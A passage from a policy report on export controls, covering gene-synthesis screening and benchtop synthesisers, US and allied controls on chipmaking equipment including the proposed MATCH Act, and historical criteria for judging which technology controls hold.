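China has a large synthesis market and no national guidance on screening, though two of its major companies, BGI and Tsingke, belong to the IGSC and say they screen. Foreign availability would remain a problem even if the United States and the EU both required screening by law, because a buyer might find a company elsewhere that did not screen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that synthesis is only one way to obtain a dangerous pathogen, and also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

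### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

Screening depends on a company seeing the order. A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make DNA itself instead of ordering it from a company, so governments have gone back to controlling equipment.

Entry 2B352 on the US export control list covers automated synthesisers designed to make continuous chains of more than 1,500 bases with an error rate below 5 per cent in a single run. Length and error rate serve the same purpose as axes and accuracy do for a milling machine. The entry does not affect sales inside the United States. The new domestic policy requires screening at 50 bases, so the entry also leaves out machines whose products a synthesis company would have to check.

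In 2023 HHS asked manufacturers to verify that everyone who buys a synthesiser is legitimate. But a check at sale cannot show what the machine will later make, and laboratories share and resell equipment. The Senate bill would regulate the sale of a machine but not what its owner makes afterwards, an objection the blogger thecounterfactual raises in *S3741 and the art of not dying*.

Built-in screening would deal with much of that problem. The synthesiser would compare each sequence with an up-to-date list before making it, and would accept jobs only from authorised users. HHS recommended this in 2023 and the 2024 framework repeated the recommendation, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The November 2026 policy goes further and will require federally funded laboratories to buy machines that refuse any job a verified screener has not authorised. It allows limited offline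 use under conditions that NIST has checked.

Screening gives the supplier much more control than the relocation sensors on Japanese machine tools, which detect only that somebody has moved the machine. A synthesiser needs the full sequence before it can start, so the screener can examine every job.

Export officials can publish the accuracy threshold for a milling machine without helping anyone build one, but a complete list of dangerous sequences could guide an attacker. HHS therefore told manufacturers of gene synthesis machines not to store such a list on the machine in a form that users could extract. Laboratories may also need to keep their orders secret, since a sequence may be a valuable unpublished invention. SecureDNA encrypts both the order and the list and compares them in encrypted form, so neither side has to reveal its data.

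Machines already in laboratories are harder to deal with. The new policy applies only to new machines, and it encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back. Some synthesisers work only with their manufacturer's chemicals, so in 2023 HHS suggested that the manufacturer could check customers whenever they buy chemicals, even if nobody checked them when the machine was sold. Customers can avoid this check if another company sells suitable chemicals.

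## Why are chipmaking controls moving from the factory to the machine?

Screening software can check each sequence before a DNA synthesiser makes it. The machines in a chip factory also copy a pattern, but no government screens the patterns, and the machines' makers usually don't know what the chips are for. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from making advanced chips by listing a few machines and restricting everything else according to which factory will receive it. Members of Congress now want to restrict far more machines, regardless of which Chinese factory orders them.

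Chip factories build circuits in layers on discs of silicon called wafers. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive layer on top. An etch tool then cuts the pattern into the film, and inspection tools measure the result and look for defects. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times. ASML of the Netherlands dominates lithography, with Nikon and Canon of Japan as its main rivals. Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan sell most deposition and etch tools, and the American company KLA leads in inspection. Many of these tools are chokepoints, meaning that few suppliers make them and they are hard to replace.

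### How an older machine makes an advanced chip

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends mainly on its light. Engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k, which cannot fall below 0.25, accounts for everything else in the process. ASML's best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With k at 0.28, these "immersion" machines print a half-pitch of about 40 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and an aperture of 0.33, so with k at 0.3 they reach about 12 nanometres.

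A factory without EUV machines can still make finer lines by splitting one layer into several passes. Two passes on an immersion machine can bring the half-pitch down to about 20 nanometres, and four to about 10. The same machine can therefore make a 28-nanometre chip for a car and a 7-nanometre chip for a phone. (These names refer to generations of technology and no longer match any dimension on the chip.) Each extra pass costs money and can introduce defects. If each extra step ruined 1 per cent of the remaining chips, 30 extra steps would ruin about a quarter of them.

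Deposition tools are also used to make both advanced and older chips. In October 2022 the United States placed export controls on equipment that could fill tiny gaps with tungsten. A company objected that factories had used tungsten deposition for more than two decades, on chips of the 90-nanometre generation and older.

### The rules of October 2022

In a later version of the rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) described its original method as a "scalpel approach". It had created a new control-list entry, 3B090, for a few tools that it considered essential to advanced chips. Exporters needed a licence to send any of them to any factory in China.

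Everything else came under an end-use rule. An exporter needed a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, even an ordinary pump, if it knew that the item would help make chips at a Chinese factory whose products passed one of these limits:

| Kind of chip | What it does | Limit in October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Processes data | 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, or transistors that are not flat |
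| DRAM | Holds data while a computer is working | Half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less |
| NAND flash | Stores data without power | 128 layers or more |

Like a component control, the rule has a technical threshold, but the threshold applies to what the factory makes instead of what the exporter ships. BIS also restricted the work of American citizens and residents at advanced Chinese factories, even when the equipment there is foreign. Commenters pointed out that no ally had similarly restricted its own engineers.

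Suppose a Chinese chipmaker orders a deposition tool from an American company. The chipmaker has two buildings, one that makes 14-nanometre processors and one that makes 28-nanometre chips for cars. The seller first checks whether the tool is on the control list. If it is, the seller needs a licence to ship it to either building and will probably not get one.

If the tool isn't on the list, whether the seller needs a licence depends on which building the tool is going to. The seller needs one for the 14-nanometre building but not for the 28-nanometre building, unless the chipmaker is on the Entity List of restricted companies. If the seller can't find out what a building makes, it still needs a licence for this kind of tool, so it gains nothing by not knowing. If the chipmaker had put both production lines in one building, the seller would need a licence even for a tool meant for car chips,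 because BIS treats the whole building as the factory. Chinese companies therefore have a reason to keep such lines in separate buildings, at least on paper.

The chipmaker could move the tool to the other building after delivery. It would need American permission, but the United States could enforce that requirement only if somebody noticed the move. One commenter told BIS that some Chinese chipmakers might resell part or all of a production line to a company that makes military products, and doubted that the United States could do anything about it. BIS replied that exporters typically have staff on site and that some licences require a Chinese import certificate. BIS had relied on similar help when McDonnell Douglas sold machine tools to China.

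The chipmaker may not even have to move the tool. It could upgrade the 28-nanometre building, or send half-finished wafers from one building to the other. In 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis described a bridge that carried wafers between two neighbouring buildings of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The United States had restricted only one of them.

### More machines and more governments

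Commenters on the 2022 rules also complained that foreign toolmakers would take the sales that American companies lost. Countries normally prevent this by agreeing on controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it works by consensus and Russia is a member. BIS said it was acting in anticipation of Wassenaar's approval, while the US government negotiated directly with the Netherlands and Japan.

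Both governments chose to control machines. They had no equivalent of the American rule on factories.

| Date | Change | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States lists a few tools and restricts all supplies to advanced factories | The machine, or the factory's chips |
| July 2023 | Japan requires licences for 23 types of equipment | The machine |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for ASML's newer immersion machines | The machine |
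| November 2023 | United States lists more tools and extends its reach over some lithography machines | The machine, or the factory's chips |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands adds two older immersion models | The machine |
| December 2024 | United States lists 24 more types of equipment and restricts 140 more companies and sites | The machine, or the buyer |

In the November 2023 revision, BIS moved the tools from entry 3B090 into two older entries, 3B001 and 3B002, because it thought companies worldwide would find this easier to follow. It also made some descriptions more precise. For example, the tungsten entry, which had covered any equipment "capable of" a certain result, now covers equipment designed to achieve that result by a stated process.

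The two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, show how the allies' rules affected each other. The Dutch threshold was based on overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up each new layer with the one below. Both models fell short of it but could still help make advanced chips. BIS does not normally control a foreign-made machine if controlled American parts make up no more than a quarter of its value. It lowered that limit to zero for machines in this overlay range going to advanced factories, so ASML needed American permission for some sales from the Netherlands. A year later the Dutch government began requiring its own licences for both models, which returned the decision to The Hague.

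The December 2024 rules extended American authority to many more foreign-made tools but exempted about 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. The exemption avoided a dispute with these two allies, but it also let their companies make sales that the American government would have refused.

### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

A lithography machine or etch tool contains subsystems from specialist suppliers. For example, an electrostatic chuck holds the wafer flat with an electric charge, and a radio-frequency generator powers the etching plasma. A Chinese company that cannot buy a complete American tool may be able to buy the parts and build its own.

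The 2022 rules required a licence for American items that would help a Chinese company develop or produce certain chipmaking tools. But this requirement depends on end use, so the seller has to know the purpose of a part that may also suit other machines, and the rule doesn't cover parts made abroad outside US jurisdiction. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for closing this gap. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a regulatory plan for BIS to put the export-control parts of the action plan into effect by the end of September 2026.

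Western toolmakers also depend on parts they buy from China, and in 2023 BIS gave them a temporary licence to continue while they looked for other suppliers.

### What China has bought and built

In October 2025 a US House committee reported that Chinese customers had spent $38 billion in 2024 with the five largest toolmakers, ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. That was 66 per cent more than in 2022 and about 39 per cent of the five companies' sales. The controls deliberately left most tools for older chips on sale, and Chinese companies were stockpiling in case the rules became stricter, so the increase doesn't prove that the controls failed. But a factory can later use many of the tools it bought for older chips to make advanced ones.

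In July 2022, three months before the rules, the analysis firm TechInsights found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. SMIC had evidently learned the process on equipment it already owned. When the Chinese electronics company Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor in August 2023, many commentators took it as proof that the controls had failed, but the earlier chip makes the phone weaker evidence of that.

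The number of chips and the yield, the share that work, are more informative. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's leading AI chips had risen from 20 per cent to almost 40 per cent in a year. That June the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while its American rival Nvidia was selling millions. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies that it made about 300,000 in 2025, more than Kessler's maximum. Some Huawei chips also contained silicon that the Taiwanese company TSMC had made for an intermediary, so the number of finished chips overstates what Chinese factories can do.

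Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly. The combined revenue of the two largest, Naura and AMEC, doubled from 19.4 billion yuan (about $2.9 billion) in 2022 to 38.9 billion yuan (about $5.4 billion) in 2024. But their foreign competitors were growing too. For every dollar that went to Naura and AMEC, Chinese customers spent about eight dollars with the five foreign companies in 2022 and about seven in 2024. This ratio is only a rough guide to market share, because it leaves out smaller Chinese companies and includes some products other than chipmaking tools.

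Lithography is much further behind. In *New Momentum, Old Problems*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter estimate that China makes only about 1 per cent of the lithography machines it needs. In December 2025 China began requiring chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. Because there are so few domestic lithography machines, factories will have to meet that target mainly with other kinds of tool.

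Chinese engineers are also trying to build an EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a prototype in Shenzhen could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government aimed to have working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

### Delay, failure and substitution

The controls have failed to stop China from making advanced chips, but they have done better at delaying it. TSMC began mass production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and 5-nanometre chips in 2020. By the end of 2025, SMIC had improved on its 7-nanometre process but still hadn't matched TSMC's 5-nanometre one. The lack of EUV machines probably explains much of that gap. ASML has never shipped one to China, and the Dutch government had been withholding the licence since 2019, so that effect comes from an older control on a single kind of machine. It is much harder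 to say how much the factory rule added to the delay.

The controls may also have encouraged Chinese companies to replace foreign tools. Commenters warned BIS in 2022 about "design out", in which foreign manufacturers remove American parts so that American rules no longer apply to their products. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October 2026 that further limits would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. ASML would lose sales under such limits, so his warning calls for some caution, but Chinese chipmakers have more reason to try an unproven domestic tool if they may lose access to the foreign one.

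However, China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022 and would have wanted its own toolmakers anyway. Sales figures also show only modest substitution of Chinese tools for foreign ones up to 2024. That may be because Chinese factories could still buy so much from abroad, in which case a broader ban would speed up substitution. Under a factory rule, a Chinese toolmaker has to compete with Applied Materials for orders from older factories. A countrywide ban would give it those customers, and the revenue and practical experience that come with them. To slow Chinese toolmakers as well, the ban would therefore have to cover the parts they buy.

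### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would do both. Its main sponsors are the Republican senator Pete Ricketts, the Democratic senator Andy Kim and the Republican representative Michael Baumgartner (FDD, *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race*, 2026). They introduced it on 2 April 2026.

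The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) covers a machine or component if no "country of concern" makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's product. The countries of concern include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The older test of foreign availability also looks at quantity and quality, but it allows supply from any country outside US jurisdiction to undermine a control. The MATCH Act would instead treat Dutch or Japanese supply as a reason to put pressure on the Netherlands or Japan.

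Officials would apply this test to most equipment, but the bill also names some machines that they must include, among them all immersion DUV machines, regardless of overlay. The bill would drop the overlay threshold, which regulators had spent three years adjusting to separate the better machines from the rest. The allies made a similar choice for machine tools when they restricted exports to Russia by customs code rather than by precision.

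The United States would impose countrywide controls on covered equipment, with a policy of refusing licences for any destination in a country of concern. The exception is existing factories owned by companies based elsewhere, such as South Korea's Samsung, so even this machine-based rule depends partly on who owns the factory.

The bill would also keep a strict rule for factories, barring nearly every item that is or could be under US jurisdiction from facilities that make advanced chips, and from any facility that Huawei, another named chipmaker or a Chinese toolmaker owns or has ever owned. The ban on toolmakers' facilities matters most for parts, because it would cut off the companies trying to build replacements for foreign tools.

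Servicing would need a licence too. The definition is broad enough to cover repairs, calibration, training, software updates and remote troubleshooting. Chipmaking tools need frequent maintenance, so this provision, unlike a ban on new sales, could affect machines that Chinese factories bought years ago.

The US government would immediately ask allied governments to adopt the same controls. After 150 days, it would either certify to Congress that they had done so or apply American controls to their exports. It could do this by claiming jurisdiction over foreign machines because of their American technology or parts, or by restricting what foreign companies may do with essential American components. ASML is vulnerable to the second method because it makes light sources for its machines in San Diego.

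Baumgartner has since offered softer versions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), from April, gives allies 240 days. So does the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Baumgartner proposed adding to the House defence bill in June.

| | April 2026, as introduced | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
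| Name for the equipment | "Covered" equipment | "Key chokepoint" equipment |
| Comparison for Chinese products | The global market leader's product | Products sold by the US and its allies |
| Machines it must include | All immersion DUV machines, some etch and deposition tools, and anything that already needs a licence for the whole country | Everything in entries 3B001 and 3B002, and some further lithography machines |
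| Time for allies to act | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
| Licence applications | Refused | Presumed refused |

The June amendment could keep some machines under control for too long. Officials would review annually which tools are chokepoints and could in principle remove one once Chinese companies made a good version, but everything in the two named entries would stay covered regardless. American and allied companies could then lose sales of a tool that China no longer needed from them, as happened with five-axis milling machines. The provisions would expire after five years, which would limit those losses.

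The amendment also lists parts that officials must consider, including electrostatic chucks, DUV light sources, optics and lasers. If the United States extended its controls abroad, BIS would have to send is-informed letters to the heads of the affected foreign toolmakers, so that none could claim not to know about the controls.

### The case against relying on factory rules

The bill's sponsors argue that adversaries are exploiting gaps in the current controls and that American companies face tighter restrictions than their foreign competitors. An American toolmaker may lose a sale to Tokyo Electron or ASML while the Chinese factory still gets its machine. The bill would apply the same rule to American and foreign toolmakers.

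A machine-based rule would also be easier to enforce. Immersion lithography machines are enormous and come from very few suppliers, so a customs officer can identify one without knowing which factory it will go to or what that factory will make in two years. A chipmaker could not avoid the rule by upgrading an older factory, moving a tool or sending wafers across a bridge to another building.

Rules based on the buyer have had other problems. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to any company they owned at least half of, which would have made it harder for them to buy through subsidiaries. Less than two months later, during trade talks with China, it suspended the change for a year.

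In another case, after the United States put one of Applied Materials' customers on the Entity List, the company moved the assembly and testing of some partly American-made equipment to South Korea and kept supplying the customer without a licence. BIS said the company had applied the wrong legal test in treating the tools as foreign. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions. The dispute was about whether American law applied to the tools at all, so the bill's wider claim to jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment is more relevant here than a countrywide rule, which would not have prevented the shipments on its own.

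### Objections from allies and industry

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders. Its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The Netherlands wants to decide for itself what Dutch companies may export. Maroš Šefčovič, the European Union's trade commissioner, has also said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

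Benson and Linafelter argue that the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot impose controls that Wassenaar has not approved. That seems too strong, since both introduced national controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. But new legislation takes time, and neither has a legal basis for quickly copying the American factory rule. That alone may make a deadline of 150 or even 240 days too short. BIS may also struggle to negotiate the details, because it has lost many experienced staff and cut back contacts with foreign governments.

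Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Estimates of China's share of the company's revenue range from about a fifth to almost a third, and CSIS gives 27 per cent for 2025. The estimates may differ because they cover different periods, or because some count only machines and leave out servicing. In Japan, Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could also lose business. Benson and Linafelter expect Tokyo to prefer multilateral talks, partly because of these commercial costs.

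Restrictions on servicing could affect buyers who have nothing to do with advanced chips. CXMT and YMTC, China's main makers of DRAM and NAND memory, depend heavily on ASML equipment. Demand from AI data centres has already made memory scarce, and prices rose by about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. If the two companies produced less, computers and phones could become more expensive everywhere. China could also retaliate against the Netherlands or Japan by withholding minerals that their factories need. In July, Beijing denounced the bill and two related measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

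These objections call for different remedies. A longer deadline would help with the legal difficulties, and an exemption for older memory factories would reduce the risk to supply, but neither would satisfy the Dutch objection to American jurisdiction. The June amendment includes a clause, meant to reassure industry, stating that nothing in the bill directs officials to impose unilateral controls that allies do not match in practice. The clause protects American toolmakers from bearing the restrictions alone but does not help ASML.

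### The annual defence bill

The sponsors have tried to pass the MATCH Act as part of the defence bill that Congress approves every year. In July, senators planned to add it to their version, along with two bills on AI chips, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The House passed its version on 22 July (Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026)), and the two chambers then had to agree on a common text.

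On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the addition of three export-control bills, apparently the same three as in July. He was the last lawmaker whose consent the leaders needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. But on 8 December IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 for further changes. Gallego still expected enough support in Congress for continued restrictions on China.

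A new text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has the same date. As of 8 December, neither it nor the MATCH Act had become law, and the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington for two days of talks to try to stop the MATCH Act.

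## Which criteria separate the controls that held from those that failed?

The argument in Congress over chipmaking machines is about 50 years old. In the 1970s, as trade with the Soviet bloc grew, the US Defense Department asked an advisory panel how to control technology exports. The panel's report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is usually called the Bucy report after the panel's chairman, Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments. Later researchers have proposed other criteria for what to control, which overlap with the panel's more than they conflict.

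### What a buyer cannot make for itself

Bucy's panel thought officials paid too much attention to finished products. It considered design and manufacturing know-how far more important than products or basic research, because a country that learns to design and build jet engines, instead of just buying one, can keep making better engines. The seller also can't take that knowledge back.

The panel compared 17 ways of transferring technology in four industries. Supplying a complete factory, or a licence with extensive teaching, was highly effective in all four. Selling a product without operating and maintenance data transferred little, because engineers who took the product apart could rarely work out how it had been made. The panel wanted to lift controls on most products and concentrate on know-how and "keystone" equipment, the special machine that completes a production line of otherwise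 ordinary machines. The Soviet Union's propeller mills and ASML's EUV machines would both count as keystone equipment.

Most members of the panel's subcommittees worked for companies with products to sell, so they had a commercial interest in this conclusion. Later evidence still supports much of their reasoning, because Chinese toolmakers gained expertise from joint ventures and from foreign companies they bought. But the reasoning doesn't work for software, because selling a program also gives the buyer the means to make more copies.

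COCOM, the Western export-control committee, adopted a related test in 1978. According to the National Academies, an item could count as strategic if the restricted countries had a shortage of it that they could not overcome within a reasonable time in a war.

Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) applied similar reasoning to what AI developers need. Flynn considered chipmaking equipment the best candidate for export controls, because American, Japanese and Dutch companies had 94 per cent of the market and a single company built the key lithography machines, a few dozen a year at about $116 million each. General-purpose AI software was a poor candidate because its developers publish it for free. For software written for one sensitive purpose, such as surveillance, Flynn preferred end-use and end-user controls.

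Flynn also warned against controlling chips before controlling the equipment that makes them, because buyers might start making their own chips. When export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer, its builders used Chinese processors instead, and less than a year and a half later it was the fastest computer in the world. But a processor takes years to design, so Chinese engineers had probably started before Intel was blocked. The control gave them a large customer, but it may not be why they started designing the processor.

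### Thresholds that go out of date

Bucy's panel expected controls to work best on technologies that change quickly. If the leading country keeps improving, a few years' delay leaves the buyer well behind. But fast change also makes thresholds obsolete, as happened with computers in the early 1990s.

*Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, describes how a US limit on computer exports became outdated. The United States required a licence to export to most destinations any computer that could perform more than 12.5 million theoretical operations a second. By 1992 companies in Brazil, China, India and several other countries outside COCOM were selling faster computers, and soon an ordinary personal computer with a Pentium chip exceeded the limit. Buyers could also link several small computers together.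 In September 1993 the Clinton administration announced that it would raise the limit to 194 million. The Commerce Department estimated that this would free about $30 billion of exports a year from licensing. By the end of March 1994 the administration had raised the limit to 1,000 million for the countries COCOM had targeted, or 500 million for those that raised nuclear concerns.

COCOM reviewed its full lists only every four years. If computer speeds doubled every two years, a limit that suited the market at one review would need to quadruple by the next.

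The computer limit also restricted something weapon designers could do without. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the United States had designed advanced nuclear weapons on far weaker computers than those on sale in the 1990s. Simulation did help designers run fewer tests, and the US Energy Department said the number with high explosives had fallen from 180 for a 1955 weapon to fewer than five. But the material for a bomb was much harder to get than a computer, so the Office of Technology Assessment thought export controls were most likely to work against nuclear weapons. It expected little from controls on biological weapons, because food and drug factories use the same equipment.

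Regulators are also slow to remove items. The Hinrich Foundation's *Optimizing export controls for critical and emerging technologies* (2024), which summarises a CSIS study, notes that fire extinguishers and life jackets were still on the American control list. The study recommends dropping items that allies don't control, that countries of concern can easily make and that no military system needs. According to the study, controls on the best machine tools can still work if the United States acts with Japan and Germany, the other main producers.

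### What officials and sellers can observe

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) look for inputs that a government can detect, measure and withhold from particular users, and that come from few suppliers. They rate computing power high on all four criteria. A cluster of 20,000 leading AI chips draws more than 25 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Officials can count the chips and measure their speed, and whoever holds a chip can cut off a user. They rate data and algorithms lower, largely because people can copy them.

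These properties help show whether a government could control something, but they don't settle whether it should. A threshold has to be measurable, but it also has to track the danger. Key length was as easy to measure as anything on the control list, yet the limits on it failed, partly because banks and spies need keys of the same length.

Sastry and colleagues also explain why rules on use may not be enough. If people can copy something and run it cheaply, officials will struggle to find every user, and a single misuse may do harm far from where it happens. This favours component controls wherever one missed case would do great harm, provided the component is hard to copy.

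Bucy's panel was sceptical of end-use promises for a different reason: a factory can change what it makes. His covering memorandum says officials should neither use end-use statements nor rely on them. The report is less absolute. It rejects such statements for know-how and says officials should not depend on them to keep manufacturing equipment out of military use. For products, it accepts that they "may have some face value" if the government can punish violations. The panel preferred to judge a product by what it would enable the buyer to do, whatever the buyer said.

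The panel also doubted that sellers would report their own customers. McDonnell Douglas later did, although the legal risk of not reporting was small. In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment found that the government had never penalised a company that had reason to suspect a weapons programme but failed to seek a licence.

A seller's commercial interests can help or hinder a control. Flynn points out that companies that sell specialised software already try to stop people copying it, while companies that give away general-purpose AI software want it to spread.

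### Agreement among suppliers

*The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, a University of Maryland study (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023), compares four approaches the United States has taken to dual-use technology. The first aims to keep a technology from everyone else, and the second to share it with allies but not adversaries. In the third, the United States joins other suppliers, including rivals, in withholding a technology from countries that might build weapons with it. The fourth, cooperative management, lets countries trade in the technology if they accept common rules on its use and some way of checking compliance.

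Denying access has been described as "a stopgap solution at best". The United States made all information about building nuclear weapons secret in 1946, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which almost every country has joined, has lasted much longer. Under it, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear power.

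This comparison probably overstates the role of cooperation. Nuclear controls had a physical advantage that controls on computers lacked, regardless of what governments agreed, because the material for a bomb is unusually difficult and expensive to produce.

Gallagher and colleagues then assess five newer technologies, using criteria such as whether each is hardware or software, how widely it has spread and how large its civilian market is. They find denial both feasible and desirable only for hypersonic technology, used in very fast missiles, and only to keep it from spreading to more countries. They acknowledge that these assessments are partly subjective.

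Exporters have often argued that the United States should drop any control on goods available elsewhere. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that this reasoning could be circular. Other governments often join a control only after the United States has gone first, and if the law limits how long it can act alone, they can wait for that period to end. An incomplete control can also be useful. A buyer who has to rely on smugglers may get too few machines or no spare parts, and the smuggling may reveal the weapons programme. Policy can therefore change foreign availability to some extent, as the sponsors of the MATCH Act hope to do.

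### Eight criteria and four regimes

These works suggest eight conditions that make a control more likely to hold: few suppliers, no comparable supply outside the control, an item that is hard to copy, a threshold that matches the level of danger, little interference with legitimate use, observable use, suppliers who cooperate, and regular revision. Having few suppliers is not enough, because one of them may be in a country that does not apply the control.

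The scores below are judgements about machine tools in 2009, encryption in the late 1990s, and gene synthesis and chipmaking equipment in late 2026.

| Condition | Machine tools | Encryption | Gene synthesis | Chipmaking equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Poor: dozens of makers in several countries | Mixed: many small makers, but US firms lead in ordinary software | Mixed: some large companies and many smaller ones | Good: five companies sell most tools |
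| No outside supply | Poor: China and Taiwan make their own mills | Mixed: foreign security products exist, but few are as convenient | Mixed: some companies don't screen | Mixed: none for EUV, some for etching and deposition |
| Hard to copy | Mixed: Chinese mills work but are less accurate | Poor: anyone can copy a program | Mixed: laboratories can buy their own synthesisers | Good: China makes about 1% of the lithography machines it needs |
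| Threshold tracks danger | Mixed: shoe moulds need five axes too | Poor: banks and spies use the same keys | Good: a toxin gene has few uses | Mixed: one machine can make car chips and AI chips |
| Little interference with legitimate use | Poor: officials approve most applications, after long waits | Poor: ordinary users get weak products | Good: over 99% of sequences passed in one trial | Mixed: most tools for older chips remain on sale |
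| Observable use | Mixed: inspectors can find a machine but not see its past work | Poor: sellers don't see messages | Mixed: companies read the order but don't see the experiment | Mixed: sellers have staff on site, but production lines share tools |
| Suppliers cooperate | Mixed: some report diversion, others falsify papers | Poor: the industry campaigns against the limits | Good: large companies ask for a legal requirement | Mixed: toolmakers seek licences but oppose wider rules |
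| Regular revision | Poor: the rule has counted axes for decades | Poor: limits lag behind code-breaking | Mixed: the latest policy came 15 months late | Good: major changes in 2023 and 2024 |

### An invented example: 10,000 sales

A small calculation with invented figures shows how some of these conditions affect the choice between a component rule and an end-use rule. Suppose companies sell 10,000 machines in a year, and 20 go to buyers who will make weapons with them. Under either rule, officials see only some of the harmful sales and recognise only some of those they see:

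harmful sales stopped = 20 × share that officials see × share of those that they recognise

Under the component rule, the seller needs a licence for any machine above a threshold. That covers 1,000 sales, of which 16 are harmful. Officials recognise and refuse eight of the 16. They eventually approve all 984 harmless sales, but those buyers have to wait.

Under the end-use rule, the seller applies for a licence only if it suspects the buyer. Sellers suspect 100 buyers, of whom only four are dangerous, and officials again recognise half of those four.

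| Rule | Harmful sales that officials see | Harmful sales stopped | Harmless sales delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component rule | 16 | 8 | 984 |
| End-use rule, when sellers notice few harmful buyers | 4 | 2 | 96 |
| End-use rule, when sellers can observe use | 18 | 9 | 96 |

The component rule stops six more harmful sales than the first end-use rule but delays 888 more harmless ones, or 148 for each extra harmful sale stopped. A government would probably accept those delays if the buyers were building nuclear weapons, but it might not if they were making rifle parts.

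Suppose instead that sellers can observe what their customers do, so they notice 18 of the 20 dangerous buyers while making the same number of false accusations. The end-use rule then stops nine harmful sales, one more than the component rule, and causes about a tenth of the delays. Because officials recognise half of the harmful sales under either rule, the end-use rule stops more of them than the component rule whenever sellers notice more than 16 of the 20 dangerous buyers.

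Foreign supply reduces the benefit of both rules but doesn't change which is better. If three quarters of the refused buyers can get a similar machine elsewhere, the component rule still makes 984 harmless customers wait but keeps machines from only two of the refused buyers.

A low refusal rate is weak evidence against a threshold. In the example, the threshold covers 80 per cent of the harmful sales, yet officials refuse fewer than 1 per cent of applications. In 1992 the United States approved 575 licence applications for machine tools and denied 12, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, but those figures don't show how many dangerous sales the rule missed.

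### Staying in force and slowing the target

A control's survival seems to depend mainly on how much legitimate trade it obstructs and how suppliers of the controlled goods react. The limits on encryption affected a large industry and eventually much of the public, and the government relented. The rule on five-axis machines scored poorly on four of the eight conditions in 2009 but survived, probably because few American companies made the machines. The size of the affected industry therefore also matters, though none of the conditions measures it directly.

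Whether a control slows its target depends more on supply. The best evidence comes from comparing machines within the chipmaking controls. Chinese companies have made much more progress in etching and deposition than in lithography, although the same governments were trying to hold them back in all three over the same years. In 2020, before the broad American controls of 2022, Flynn had already identified lithography as especially hard to replicate, so that judgement was not made in hindsight.

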